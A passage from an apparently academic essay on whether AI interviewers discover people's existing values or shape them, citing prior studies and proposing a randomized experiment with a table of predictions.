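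These figures suggest that people were content with the process, but they don't show where the values came from. A participant would feel well represented if the interview had found a value she already held, but she might feel the same if it had offered an attractive description that she was happy to adopt. Participants in Yun and colleagues' study gave random personas a score of 51 out of 100, so people may give agreeable descriptions some credit whatever their source.

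Asking which card is wiser also elicits a judgment of worth rather than an attitude, and that judgment is close to Taylor's strong evaluation. Someone can judge patience wiser than frankness in a difficult conversation and still value frankness more.

Interview questions can also presuppose an account of where values come from. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) used an AI interviewer that asked people about an important relationship in their lives and was instructed to explore how it had shaped their identity, values or perspective. The interviewer would prompt Nadia to trace her love of craft to her grandfather's clocks if she chose him, or to say that her younger brother had taught her to care for people if she chose him instead. Either explanation could be true, but she might never have made the connection without being asked.

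### An experiment that could separate the views

Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring people's values before an AI interview, or again some time afterwards, so that researchers don't mistake the interview's influence for a lasting priority. Researchers could go further by finding several hundred people facing decisions like Nadia's and using their old messages to predict what each of them valued. They would then randomly assign each person to one of two AI interviewers, one suggesting that the person cares most about finishing things and the other that they care most about looking after people. A month later, before anyone had made a decision, a different interviewer would ask neutral questions.

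The main views predict different results:

| | Values exist before the interview | Describing values partly makes them | Endorsing a value is enough to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old messages clearly favour one description | people return to that description | people return to that description | people keep whichever description they endorsed |
| Old messages fit both descriptions equally well | the first interviewer makes no lasting difference | people tend to keep the first interviewer's description | people keep whichever description they endorsed |

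Each existing study lacks something this comparison needs. Rahman and colleagues assigned people at random but followed them for only one session and had no record of their earlier lives. Yun and colleagues had a month of conversations, but every participant received the same kind of explanation, and nobody checked later whether the revised self-descriptions lasted.

If people whose messages fitted both descriptions did keep the one their interviewer had suggested, a defender of the detection view could say that these people had always valued both things and that each interviewer had drawn attention to one of them. This is plausible, since most people care to some extent about finishing things and about looking after others. But the interview would still have determined which of the two took priority.
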